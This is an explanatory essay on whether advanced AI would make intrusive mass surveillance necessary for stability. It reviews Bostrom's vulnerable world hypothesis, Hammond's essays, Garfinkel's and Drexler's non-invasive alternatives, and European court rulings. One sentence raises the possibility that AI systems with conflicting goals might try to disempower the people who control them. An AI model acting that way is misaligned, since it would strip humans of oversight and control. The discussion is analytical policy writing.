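# Would advanced AI make mass surveillance necessary for stability, and what are the alternatives?

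## What counts as intrusive surveillance, and what is a non-invasive alternative?

Mass surveillance is the monitoring of all or much of a population, usually by a state and in the name of preventing crime or attack. Artificial intelligence (AI) may put the means of mass killing into more hands. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect a burst of AI-driven research to make gene synthesis cheaper and to lower the skill needed to make a bioweapon. AI also makes surveillance cheap, because software can sift through recordings and records that no police force could have paid people to review. Some writers conclude that closely monitoring everyone will become necessary to keep order. Others reply that societies can find threats, block them or survive them without exposing the private lives of people who pose no threat.

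Four works set the terms of this dispute. Garfinkel (2018), in a talk at Effective Altruism Global in San Francisco, described two bad futures, one with too much surveillance and one with too little, and argued that technology could make the tradeoff between them less severe. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) proposes that at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of three essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, places liberal democracy between an AI-run panopticon and the collapse of the state. Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* (2024) rejects the choice between invasive surveillance and vulnerability in favour of structured transparency, which means designing an information flow so that agreed parties learn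 agreed facts and nothing else.

These writers do not all mean the same thing by surveillance, and much of their disagreement comes from focusing on different parts of it.

### The four stages

Surveillance has four stages. Somebody collects data about people, a person or a program analyses it, a person looks at the results, and somebody acts on them, for example with a search, a fine or an arrest.

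Garfinkel illustrates why the stages matter with a police officer who wants to know whether a bag holds a bomb. Without tools, the officer can either open the bag and see everything else in it, some of which may be embarrassing, or leave it shut and not find out. With a sniffer dog, collection and analysis both take place in the dog's nose, and the officer opens the bag only if the dog barks. If the dog is perfectly accurate, the officer learns whether there is a bomb and nothing more about anyone.

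In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. The United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights divided bulk interception, the copying of communications in great quantity from the links that carry them, into four stages. First, the intelligence services intercept and store the traffic. They then search it, mostly automatically, using "selectors" such as an email address. Next, an analyst reads the results. Finally, the services keep, use and share the resulting intelligence. The British government argued that it meaningfully interfered with privacy only when it selected communications for examination. The Court disagreed. It held that the right to respect for private life applied at every stage and that the interference grew from each stage to the next, although intercepting communications and immediately discarding them was not a great intrusion. Storing data about someone's private life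 was already an interference, even if the data was in coded form that only a computer could make intelligible.

The British position is partly right, because people with access to data can abuse it in ways that software alone does not. Garfinkel mentions that the US National Security Agency had a jargon word, LoveInt, for staff looking up their partners and former partners. But the position overlooks two problems. First, stored data remains available to whoever runs the store next. Bostrom quotes a writer who imagines compulsory cameras in every home, which the police switch on only with a warrant and use scrupulously within the law for many years. Such a system would still be hard to dismantle and very potent in the wrong hands. Second, a system can do harm without any human looking at the data. Garfinkel noted in 2018 that some Chinese provinces used cameras to recognise jaywalkers' faces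 and fine them automatically.

Analysing data can also be intrusive, even when nobody minded giving it up. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this point in a statement of 26 February on why his company opposes the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance. The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record is harmless alone, and no official collected it, but AI can automatically combine these records into a picture of any person's life, and do this for a whole population. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not explicitly prohibit this practice.

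Amodei had a stake in the question, since Anthropic's talks with the Department of Defense broke down over safeguards of this kind. Scott (2026), who recounts the breakdown in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* and wants Congress to stop such analysis, writes for a privacy advocacy group. But the European Court had no contract at stake, and it had reached a similar view five years earlier. It was considering communications data, the record of who contacted whom, when and from where. It found that such data, taken in bulk, can give an intimate picture of a person by mapping their social contacts, locations and browsing. It would not assume that taking this data is less intrusive than taking the content of the messages.

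Bostrom's imagined High-tech Panopticon runs through all four stages. Everyone wears a camera and microphone around the neck. The device uploads video and sound continuously, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where an officer watches and listens and can then question the wearer over an audio link or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom includes privacy protections, such as automatic blurring of intimate body parts and the option of hiding faces until they are needed for an investigation. On most days, no human would watch most people's feeds.

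For this subject, the best definition of **intrusive surveillance** is monitoring that exposes to its operators the private lives of many people whom nobody suspects of anything. "Exposes" includes what the operators could look at as well as what they do look at. Otherwise, a complete archive of everyone's conversations would count as harmless until an official opened it. A system whose operators truly cannot look would not be intrusive under this definition, and the dispute depends partly on whether anyone can build such a system at the scale of a country.

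### Targeted and mass surveillance

Targeted surveillance follows a person already under suspicion, while mass surveillance searches a population for grounds of suspicion. In cases on targeted interception, the European Court of Human Rights had required national law to state which offences could justify an order and which categories of people the state could listen to. In 2021 it accepted that these requirements do not readily carry over to bulk interception, which states use mostly to gather foreign intelligence and to catch cyberattacks, spies and terrorists early. It also accepted that "reasonable suspicion" is less relevant to bulk interception, because the purpose is in principle preventive. The Court allowed the practice but required other safeguards, including authorisation by a body independent of the executive.

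In practice, mass and targeted surveillance mix. An agency can search material it has already collected in bulk for one person's email address, and an analyst may then read only the matches. The collection is mass surveillance but the reading is targeted, so a government that calls the programme targeted and a campaigner who calls it mass surveillance may both be right.

The distinction matters for the argument about AI. Preventive policing means stopping a crime by detecting and intercepting its preparation. Targeted methods may be enough if the danger comes from a known group. But if it could come from anyone with a laptop who wants to do harm, police who wait for a reason to suspect someone may act too late. This creates pressure to collect data on everybody. Much of the work on less invasive schemes tries to resist that pressure, either by keeping the later stages of surveillance narrow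 or by analysing data without gathering it in readable form.

### What stability means

Advocates of surveillance want it for the sake of stability, which means both the absence of catastrophic attack, whether by individuals, groups, states or AI systems, and a political order that neither collapses nor becomes tyrannical. MacAskill and Moorhouse take seriously the possibility that AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests might try to disempower the people who control them.

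Bostrom uses the term more narrowly. He calls the world "stabilized" against a dangerous technology when policing or governance has changed enough to keep that technology from causing a catastrophe. His threshold is civilizational devastation, which he defines as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He set the threshold well short of extinction because he wanted a harm grave enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. An attack that killed five million people would fall far below it, yet hardly anyone would call the society that suffered the attack stable. With a lower threshold, more threats would qualify as catastrophic, but each would do less to justify extreme measures.

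Bostrom's usage also leaves out the political half, so a world could be stabilized in his sense and still be oppressive. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis alone is concerned, it would in theory be satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a stabilization scheme on everyone else in an emergency. He warns that stronger surveillance could help despotic regimes protect themselves from rebellion, and he doesn't say whether its benefits outweigh its risks overall.

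Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, governments, and free societies*, supply what is missing. They start from the "narrow corridor" of Acemoglu and Robinson, a picture of free societies as a delicate balance between the capacity of the state and the liberty of individuals. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match skilled people across most kinds of mental work, could push a society out of the corridor on either side. On one side lies a "despotic Leviathan", a state that AI has equipped to watch and control its people. On the other lies an "absent Leviathan", a state that has lost its legitimacy to private actors whom AGI has made powerful. (Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state.)

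The two halves of stability are hard to pursue separately. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that AI that can process vast amounts of data could help an authoritarian government identify dissenters, and that better surveillance could also help stop bioterrorists or a group plotting a coup. Because a coup can lead to tyranny, the same surveillance can protect or undermine the political half of stability, depending on who controls it.

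### Non-invasive control, and four questions for every option

A **non-invasive control** prevents or limits harm without exposing the private lives of people who aren't suspected of anything. Some controls screen information, as the sniffer dog does. Others restrict materials. For example, Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that not everyone can buy a synthesis machine. Safeguards inside AI models and at the companies that provide them are also non-invasive controls. Other controls limit the harm from an attack. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention stockpiles of advanced protective equipment and indoor far-UVC lamps, which emit a form of ultraviolet light and gather no data about anyone.

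Some real measures fit neither definition, such as the background checks Bostrom lists for staff in certain biological laboratories. These checks are invasive because they expose private facts about people under no suspicion, but they are not intrusive surveillance of a population because they cover only a small workforce that chose the job. Non-invasive measures can also have drawbacks. A licence requirement, for example, can slow honest research without exposing anyone's private life. Even Garfinkel, who is among the most hopeful about escaping the trade-off between privacy and security, thinks it implausible to deny that the trade-off exists.

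Four questions make it possible to compare measures as unlike one another as a neck-worn camera and a ceiling lamp.

1. Which threats does it stop?
2. Who learns what about whom?
3. How easily can someone turn it to repression?
4. How does it fail?

Sniffer dogs are a non-invasive alternative, but their use is limited. They can find explosives in nearby bags, but they do nothing about germs or missiles. Much larger surveillance systems have gaps too. Bostrom concedes that it is unclear how surveillance of a state's own citizens would help against conflict between states, and that it might well make such conflict worse.

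The officer learns one fact about the owner of the bag. The owner also learns something, because anyone can see that the police used a dog and hear whether it barked. By contrast, governments often keep their methods of selecting people for search secret because they say publicity would help people evade them. The public then cannot tell whether the methods are accurate or fair.

A dog trained to detect explosives is harder to use for repression than a network of cameras with face recognition. The dog is of little use against a newspaper editor, whereas the cameras need only a new list of faces. Using a monitoring system for purposes other than the one that justified it is usually called function creep. Hammond, in essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the example of American security measures adopted after the attacks of September 2001, which outlasted the fear that produced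 them and in some cases were later used against domestic threats.

Surveillance systems can fail in at least two ways. A false positive occurs when the system flags an innocent person or harmless act as a threat, as when a bomb-sniffing dog reacts to a sandwich and an officer searches a stranger's belongings. A miss occurs when the system fails to flag a real threat, such as a bomb. Garfinkel sees an advantage for software because engineers can measure the error rate of a face recognition system, while nobody knows how often a given officer's hunches are right. A public that knows the error rate, he adds, can debate whether it is too high. How much each error matters depends on what the system is for. At an airport, a miss may lead to the loss of an aircraft. If one person could devastate a civilization with a single weapon, even one miss would be unacceptable, but a system tuned never to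 miss would produce false positives across the whole population.

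## Why might advanced AI make intrusive surveillance the only route to a stable order?

Bostrom's 2019 paper gives the most detailed argument that only surveillance could keep the world stable. It is about technology in general, and AI appears mostly as a means of surveillance. MacAskill and Moorhouse supply the link to AI as a threat. They expect AI to speed up research in many fields at once, and faster research would uncover any dangerous inventions sooner. Hammond's essays, and his later paper with Bullock and Krier, start from AI itself and reach surveillance through a different argument.

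### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, and Bostrom attributes this to luck, since nobody has been especially careful.

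Bostrom's example of a black ball is a nuclear bomb that anyone could build. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Scientists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

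Szilard would have tried to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and each explanation would have spread the secret further. Suppose he had convinced the US government, and it had banned nuclear physics outside its own laboratories. It would have had to close university departments without giving a reason, and some of the displaced physicists would have worked out why. Even if none of them had talked, scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. The government could then have tried to remove the materials, but modern economies need metal, and broken glass would have remained in the countryside for years. Meanwhile, extortionists, nihilists and people who were just curious would have been blowing up cities. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, the survivors live without glass or electricity, among informants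 and frequent police raids, and people caught with the wrong materials are summarily executed. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

The story shows how a society that never wanted surveillance could end up with a brutal form of it after every milder measure had failed. But Bostrom makes the milder measures fail by assuming a technology whose ingredients are everywhere, whose recipe fits in a sentence and against which there is no defence. Being able to conceive of such a technology doesn't make it likely, and Bostrom doesn't claim that it does.

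### What makes the present order vulnerable

Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition", and he gives it three features.

1. **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
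2. **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve its hardest problems of cooperation, above all where states believe their vital security is at stake.
3. **Diverse motives.** Many people and states pursue money, power or status, and a few people would act to destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make civilizational devastation extremely likely, unless it has by then moved far enough out of the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation here means that at least 15 per cent of the world's people die or that world output more than halves for over a decade. This is a very high threshold. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity,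 and the Great Depression reduced world output by an estimated 15 per cent at most.

The case for surveillance rests mainly on what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology is, the less easy it has to be to use, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape, and the world might not count as vulnerable. It would count if the same team could spend the year making a germ that kills billions from a single release, because only one such team would have to succeed. A city-destroying bomb that one person could make in an afternoon would not have to threaten civilization by itself, because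 hundreds of people acting separately would each destroy a city. Bostrom thinks this almost follows from the law of large numbers, since even a tiny fraction of a vast population is a lot of people. His definitions don't establish how large that fraction is or whether AI has given such people the means, which are questions of evidence.

He describes three other types, for which surveillance matters less. In a Type-2a vulnerability, a technology gives states or other powerful actors an incentive to cause devastation, for example if the nuclear power that struck first would escape retaliation. Watching citizens does not change a government's reasons to strike, though it might make arms treaties easier to verify. In a Type-2b vulnerability, many actors each do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as in a far worse version of global warming. The authorities can penalise polluters afterwards,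 and it does little harm if a few escape. A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden danger that devastates civilization by accident, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. The police would have had no plot to discover, because everyone involved would have acted in good faith.

### The argument by elimination

Bostrom writes that humanity could, in principle, stabilize a vulnerable world in four ways. It could restrict technological development, change the range of human motives, or establish either extremely effective preventive policing or effective global governance. He argues that restricting technology and changing motives can give only limited protection.

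Giving up technological development altogether would mean ending invention almost everywhere. Bostrom considers this unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe, his term for human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. He does favour abandoning some lines of research, such as laser enrichment of uranium, and trying to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. But if no adequate defence is ever developed, slowing a dangerous technology only delays the danger.

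Changing people's motives may do little to reduce the risk. If a single person can end civilization, having fewer people who want to do so helps only if none remain. Bostrom suggests that halving this group, the "apocalyptic residual", might reduce the overall risk from Type-1 threats by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require, and the number could vary by several orders of magnitude.

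A simple model gives the same range. Let *R* be the number of people willing to attack. Suppose the number needed for devastation is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and so on up to some limit above *R*. The chance that *R* people are enough is then proportional to the logarithm of *R*. Halving *R* lowers its base-10 logarithm by about 0.3. If *R* is 1,000, the logarithm falls from 3 to 2.7, so the risk falls by 10 per cent. If *R* is a million, the logarithm falls from 6 to 5.7 and the risk by 5 per cent.

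Motives matter more in the early years of a technology, when only a few specialists can use it. Bostrom thinks that screening the staff of certain laboratories could then make a real difference and give everyone else time to prepare.

He also considers several narrower measures:

- **Censorship** is at best a stopgap, because somebody else can make the same discovery. It can also backfire. Bostrom thinks the open debate about whether to publish certain avian flu results may have drawn more attention to them than quiet publication would have.
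- **Restricting materials** is an excellent defence against some threats and useless against others. It fails when the ingredients are already everywhere, as glass, metal and batteries are.
- **Deterrence** fails against people who accept ruin as the price of what they want. Some of them would attack even if they were certain to be caught.
- **Caution** on the part of one actor would do almost nothing against a Type-1 threat. It could help to avert a Type-0 accident, provided that less careful actors did not follow with the same technology.
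- **Risk assessment** lowers the danger only if it leads somebody to take another countermeasure.

This leaves policing and governance, and for some threats Bostrom thinks the world would need both. If one release of a germ could kill billions, a single country that declined to watch its citizens would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares a country that refused because its constitution protects privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, and he says other states would have grounds for complaint. His argument therefore supports worldwide surveillance, which could involve forcing it on democracies that had voted against it.

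Bostrom rejects censorship, deterrence and other alternatives to surveillance as general solutions because each would fail against some conceivable technology, but they might still work against the technologies that humanity actually encounters. If a weapon requires an ingredient that few firms sell, controlling those firms may be enough, and Bostrom recommends partial measures of this kind for biotechnology. He also judges the alternatives mostly one at a time, although several imperfect measures together could stop attacks that would get past any one of them.

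Bostrom also holds surveillance to a lower standard than its alternatives. He says its success would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether police can tell them from innocent activity. He claims that a state making full use of today's technology could plausibly stabilize "a considerable chunk" of the Type-1 spectrum, and more as the technology improves. By that account surveillance is also a partial solution, though a broader one. Bostrom would answer that breadth matters most when nobody knows which technology will come next, since narrower protections cover only some scenarios and perhaps only for a while. That is a fair reason to want a capability with broad scope, but it doesn't prove that nothing else would work.

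### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom uses the High-tech Panopticon, a system of neck-worn cameras and monitoring stations, to illustrate preventive policing in its fullest form. He calls the device a "freedom tag", and a footnote confirms that the name is meant to sound Orwellian. People could take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, including most buildings and vehicles. Wearers would be arrested only in the small fraction of cases where they ignored repeated warnings. Encryption would not protect anyone from this system, because the cameras would capture what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

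The system would blur bodies, hide faces and encrypt the recordings during upload, while software and human supervisors would watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom also sketches a version in which the system would send an anonymised clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities would receive the original only if at least ten of them thought it deserved investigation. These protections would restrain a nosy officer but do much less to restrain whoever controls the whole system, because the system has to keep the faces on file to reveal them when an investigation needs them.

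Bostrom sees two ways the Panopticon could come about. Societies might accept one convenient form of monitoring after another until full coverage is a small further step. Or a visible catastrophe might frighten governments into a crash programme. He expects that if a few major cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Wearing a tag is mild by comparison, and he suggests that a government might require it only of people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern", instead of imprisoning them.

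Bostrom also argues that the system may soon be affordable. He writes that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, monitoring the entire world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. (The online magazine Inverse reported the $140 as the price of a tag, but it is the cost of monitoring one person for a year.) The 1 per cent claim narrowly fails at market exchange rates but holds at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the lower prices in poorer countries. Monitoring the 2019 population of roughly 7.7 billion would have cost about $1.1 trillion a year. At market exchange rates, world GDP that year was almost $88 trillion, according to the World Economic Forum's *Chart of the Day* (2020), so the share would have been about 1.2 per cent. The World Bank's *The size of the world economy in 2019* gives $133 trillion at purchasing power parity, which makes the share about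 0.8 per cent.

Bostrom does not say whether he means market rates or purchasing power. Market rates seem better suited to cameras and computer chips, which sell at similar prices everywhere, while purchasing power seems better suited to the wages of local officers. The gap between the two matters less than the $140 figure, which is a supposition about a future price and has no breakdown. That is about 38 cents a day to cover the device, uploading and analyzing continuous video, and a share of the monitoring stations.

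The cost would also be harder for poor countries to bear than world averages suggest. The World Bank found that average consumption in five African economies was under $950 per person in 2019, even after adjusting for local prices. A yearly bill of $140 would take more than a seventh of that. Since a worldwide system can't leave poor countries out, rich ones would have to fund it. Bostrom also expects savings. If the system worked as advertised, it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons, perhaps by enough to pay for itself.

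### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom thinks governments might have too little warning if they wait for a civilization-threatening technology to appear before building a mass surveillance system. Waiting would spare people from living under surveillance if no such technology appeared. But if a laboratory published a result and a blogger worked out how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction, the world could have only days or even hours to respond. A reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, in addition to the time needed to win political support.

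International agreement could take even longer. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that they were living under the threat of annihilation. They could have reduced it substantially by getting rid of most of their nuclear weapons, but after decades of effort they achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom acknowledges the Montreal Protocol, which successfully dealt with the destruction of the ozone layer, as a counterexample, but he thinks it would be rash to count on countries cooperating in time.

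He suggests developing the means of surveillance and interception in advance and holding them in reserve, at first using them far below their full extent. This would demand more than the word "standby" implies. No government could distribute billions of tags within hours, so a system that had to start that quickly would need sensors already on people's bodies or in their homes, and trained staff at the monitoring stations. People would live with the equipment in place and rely on its operators not to switch it on.

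Bostrom admits that such a system may make oppression more likely, because someone could seize or misuse it. He replies first that designers could use structured transparency, so that the system would run only with the permission of several independent parties. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to this, but leaves open how likely it is to be achieved in practice. Second, he argues that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a more dangerous one begun in a panic. This assumes that the careful project would survive the panic with its safeguards intact, and he gives no evidence for that.

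### How much Bostrom claims

Bostrom regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He argues that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say whether the reason outweighs the objections, which he deliberately hardly discusses. The hypothesis supports the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, but not the enforcement of ordinary laws or popular opinions, even though the same hardware could be used for both.

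Bostrom presented the same idea at a TED conference in April 2019, in a conversation published as *How civilization could destroy itself* (2019). About a week later, Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, reported in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* that he had made a case for mass government surveillance. Bostrom told the paper that his work "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said he was observing that a general capacity to survive a black ball would require extremely effective preventive policing, supported by mass surveillance, and ways of solving the worst global coordination problems. He also acknowledged "massive risks" in both.

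The clarification is accurate, but it makes less difference than it seems to. Anyone who believes that a black ball is likely, and that humanity needs general protection from it, will find it hard to avoid concluding that surveillance is necessary. Bostrom avoids that conclusion by leaving open whether a black ball is likely. A government that trusted its own threat assessments might accept it.

### Hammond's x-ray glasses

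Hammond reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone can destroy civilization. In his first essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he asks readers to imagine that everybody suddenly gets cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing and even work on old photographs. A friend might notice a tumour early, but the glasses would also be a disaster for privacy and security. Nobody would have broken into anything; the harm would arise because society had been arranged around what the naked eye can see.

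He describes three possible responses. People could change their culture and stop minding, for example by embracing nudism. They could adapt, with lead underwear and impenetrable walls. Or the state could ban or regulate the glasses and create an "x-ray Leviathan" to inspect everyone's eyewear and punish offenders. Voluntary restraint would not last, because each person gains by wearing the glasses whatever others do. Everyone would end up with a pair, even if all would prefer a world without them. Enforcement is ironic because the state must inspect everybody to stop them from spying on one another.

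The glasses stand for AI. Hammond notes that AI can already detect people in a room from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals, recognise them by their gait, and use a microphone to work out what they are typing. He expects most people to use such powers harmlessly, but he borrows the writer Nassim Taleb's idea of a minority rule, by which a small, inflexible group determines the rules for everyone else. For example, many shared spaces ban peanuts although fewer than 2 per cent of Americans are allergic to them, and airport security changed for every passenger after 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001.

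Hammond thinks the reaction to those attacks was excessive. People newly afraid of flying drove instead, which by one estimate caused 1,600 additional traffic deaths in the following year. While Bostrom asks what a civilization would have to do to survive, Hammond predicts what frightened societies will do, whether or not they have to. If AI made parks, shops and offices feel as exposed as aircraft, he expects that many would end up operating like airports.

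It is less clear who would do the monitoring. Samuel Hammond's second essay for the Foundation for American Innovation starts from Thomas Hobbes's case for a powerful sovereign. Hammond argues that as technology gives individuals more power to harm one another, a society tends towards either civil conflict or harsh enforcement. In liberal democracies, however, the constitution restrains the state more than it restrains companies. If AI could reliably detect lies, the Fifth Amendment would still protect an American defendant from having to incriminate himself, but most private organisations would face no such limit. An employer could analyse a secret recording of a worker's face, which would make the law against compulsory lie-detector tests unenforceable. Hammond therefore expects the most extreme monitoring to move into private hands and liberal governments to lose power relative to the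 rest of society.

The third essay for the Foundation for American Innovation follows this path into the 2040s, assuming the US government barely adapts. Neighbourhoods buy drones and link hundreds of doorbell cameras, so residents get an alert when a camera recognises a known burglar's walk. Later, cities turn into something like company towns. Checkpoints scan cars for contraband and record passengers' identities, and the authorities test sewage for engineered germs. Outside the secure zones, militias rob rural holdouts.

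Hammond calls security of this kind opt-in because residents can leave if they dislike the rules. That freedom is worth little if armed gangs are waiting beyond the checkpoint. In his scenario, surveillance also continues after the state collapses. Under both the AI Leviathan and the private city, people under no suspicion expose much of their lives to somebody else. Private city residents may be able to choose who watches them, which is an improvement, but only for those who can afford to move.

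He presents this as informed speculation about what would happen by default, and he does not think these are the only options. His picture of the 2040s also includes open societies with digital governments like Estonia's, strengthened by AI. He wants a "constrained AI Leviathan", a subject he left for a fourth essay. For now, he hopes for defensive uses of AI, which might make adaptation easier than enforcement.

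### The narrow corridor

Bullock and colleagues develop these themes into a broader account of how free societies survive or fail. Hammond is one of the three authors, so the paper should not count as independent support for his position. They argue that the corridor between a despotic state and an absent one is narrow because the state and society are each always trying to gain power at the other's expense. A new technology can upset the balance, and AGI could strengthen both sides at once.

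The state would mainly gain what the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility. Governments can regulate only what they can measure. Police now usually look at camera footage after somebody reports a crime, whereas an AI model could analyse every feed continuously. As monitoring becomes cheaper, governments can watch more kinds of activity and enforce existing laws more strictly. In the paper's example, the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall a self-driving feature in 2022 that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this, and police usually let it pass. Legislators often write strict laws expecting officials to use discretion, so perfect enforcement could become oppressive without any new law or ill intent.

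AGI could also make society harder for governments to understand. It could help people build intricate financial structures, invent convincing false identities, and hide among the activity of billions of AI agents. Bullock and colleagues foresee a "legibility arms race" between monitoring and concealment. This complicates the usual assumption that AI makes surveillance easy. A government losing the race might collect more data about ordinary people while understanding less about the skilled attackers it most feared.

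The paper recommends alternatives to a panopticon: technologies that analyse data without revealing it, human supervision of automated decisions, and "authorized privacy piercing" in carefully defined circumstances. Its argument relies on general mechanisms and historical parallels with the printing press and industrialisation. These make it plausible that AGI could push a society out of the corridor on either side, but they don't show which push would be stronger.

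The three arguments would fail for different reasons. Bostrom's case for universal surveillance depends on a technology that could cause enormous devastation and that no set of narrower measures could contain. Without such a technology, his case fails, even if AI does a great deal of lesser harm. Hammond's prediction requires only rare attackers and widespread fear, so it could come true even if Bostrom's hypothesis is false, but a society that adapted quickly enough could escape it. For Bullock and colleagues, surveillance is one of the two ways to lose a free society, so a state that expanded it to prevent disorder could leave the corridor on the other side.

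The arguments also differ on how many people must take part. A private city can protect its residents from burglars and drones whatever its neighbours do, but its checkpoints would offer little protection against a germ that could kill billions after a single release elsewhere. This is why Bostrom wants every country inside the system.

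## Has AI put mass destruction within reach of small groups?

Bostrom's argument applies only if some people want to cause mass harm and a technology lets them do it. Whether AI is bringing those conditions closer depends on how many people are willing, what share of them could make a serious attempt, and how often a serious attempt would succeed. Multiplying these three numbers gives the expected number of successful attacks.

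*expected successes = willing people × capable share × chance of success*

AI mostly affects the last two. People who fear AI-assisted terrorism tend to focus on the number of fanatics, while people who doubt it focus on the difficulty of laboratory work. Both can be right. Thousands of willing people pose little danger to civilization if none of them can build the weapon, but a weapon that usually fails is still dangerous if enough people try it.

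### How many people are willing

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and that no threat of punishment would deter them. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. He offers no survey or crime statistics to support this rate. His appeal to the law of large numbers is a good argument that the number is above zero, but it gives no basis for estimating whether the number is closer to 80 or 8,000.

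Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, sought nuclear and biological weapons, and so did Al-Qaeda. Bostrom believes both would probably have used them. But these were organised groups, and it's hard to estimate a rate per million individuals from two groups.

The motives of people willing to cause mass destruction also matter. A government can sometimes bargain with a group that uses violence to win territory or concessions, and a global plague would kill that group's own supporters. Bargaining doesn't work with people who want destruction for its own sake, but there are probably fewer of them, and they may struggle to recruit competent colleagues. Bostrom's list of reasons why someone might destroy a city includes extortion as well as nihilism and delusion. Deterrence works on some extortionists, so the list is a poor guide to how many people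 can't be deterred.

Successful biological attacks are very rare. In Transformer's February 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to do it. The few who do rarely also have the biological expertise and resources. Amodei, in an essay that Transformer quotes, worries that AI will close this gap by making intelligence available to people who are malicious but otherwise average. He believes there may be many of them.

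The two men disagree about what has held attackers back. If attackers mainly lacked skill, AI could remove that obstacle, and the lack of catastrophes so far would be little guide to the future. If they mainly lacked desire, AI changes much less. The record is too short to settle the question. Modern biotechnology is only a few decades old, so a catastrophe that happens once a century could easily not have happened yet.

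The number of people willing to cause mass destruction isn't fixed either. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković complains that Bostrom pays little attention to who these people are and what made them willing. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them. The effect is named after an astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, stronger surveillance could create conditions that produce more of the people it is meant to catch.

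A novel is weak evidence for this, and the same novel has a second villain, an American billionaire radicalised by ecological ideology. Still, Ćirković has found a real gap in Bostrom's argument, because Bostrom treats the residual as a roughly constant fraction of humanity and no data show that it is.

### What halving the number would achieve

Bostrom's claim that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent assumes that the number of attackers needed for devastation is as likely to fall within one power of ten as within the next. The same reasoning covers larger cuts. If the number needed could lie anywhere across *W* powers of ten, from one person up to everyone who is willing, then dividing the number of willing people by *k* removes this share of the risk:

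*log₁₀(k) / W*

With 8,000 willing people *W* is 3.9, and halving their number removes 7.7 per cent of the risk, which falls between Bostrom's two figures.

| Willing people divided by | Risk removed, *W* = 3 | Risk removed, *W* = 3.9 | Risk removed, *W* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 10 | 33% | 26% | 17% |
| 100 | 67% | 51% | 33% |

Even a programme that turned 99 of every 100 would-be destroyers away from violence would leave about half the risk in the middle case.

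The result depends heavily on the even spread, which gives a weapon that one person could use to end civilization as much weight as a weapon that would take thousands. Bostrom presents this as a way to reason when nobody knows what is coming, not as a finding about weapons. In his example, a technology is about as likely to let an average person kill a million people as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. His threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths, which would take 1,200 successful attackers with the weakest of these weapons and one with the strongest. Halving the number of attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would then make no difference, since 4,000 is more than enough with any of these weapons.
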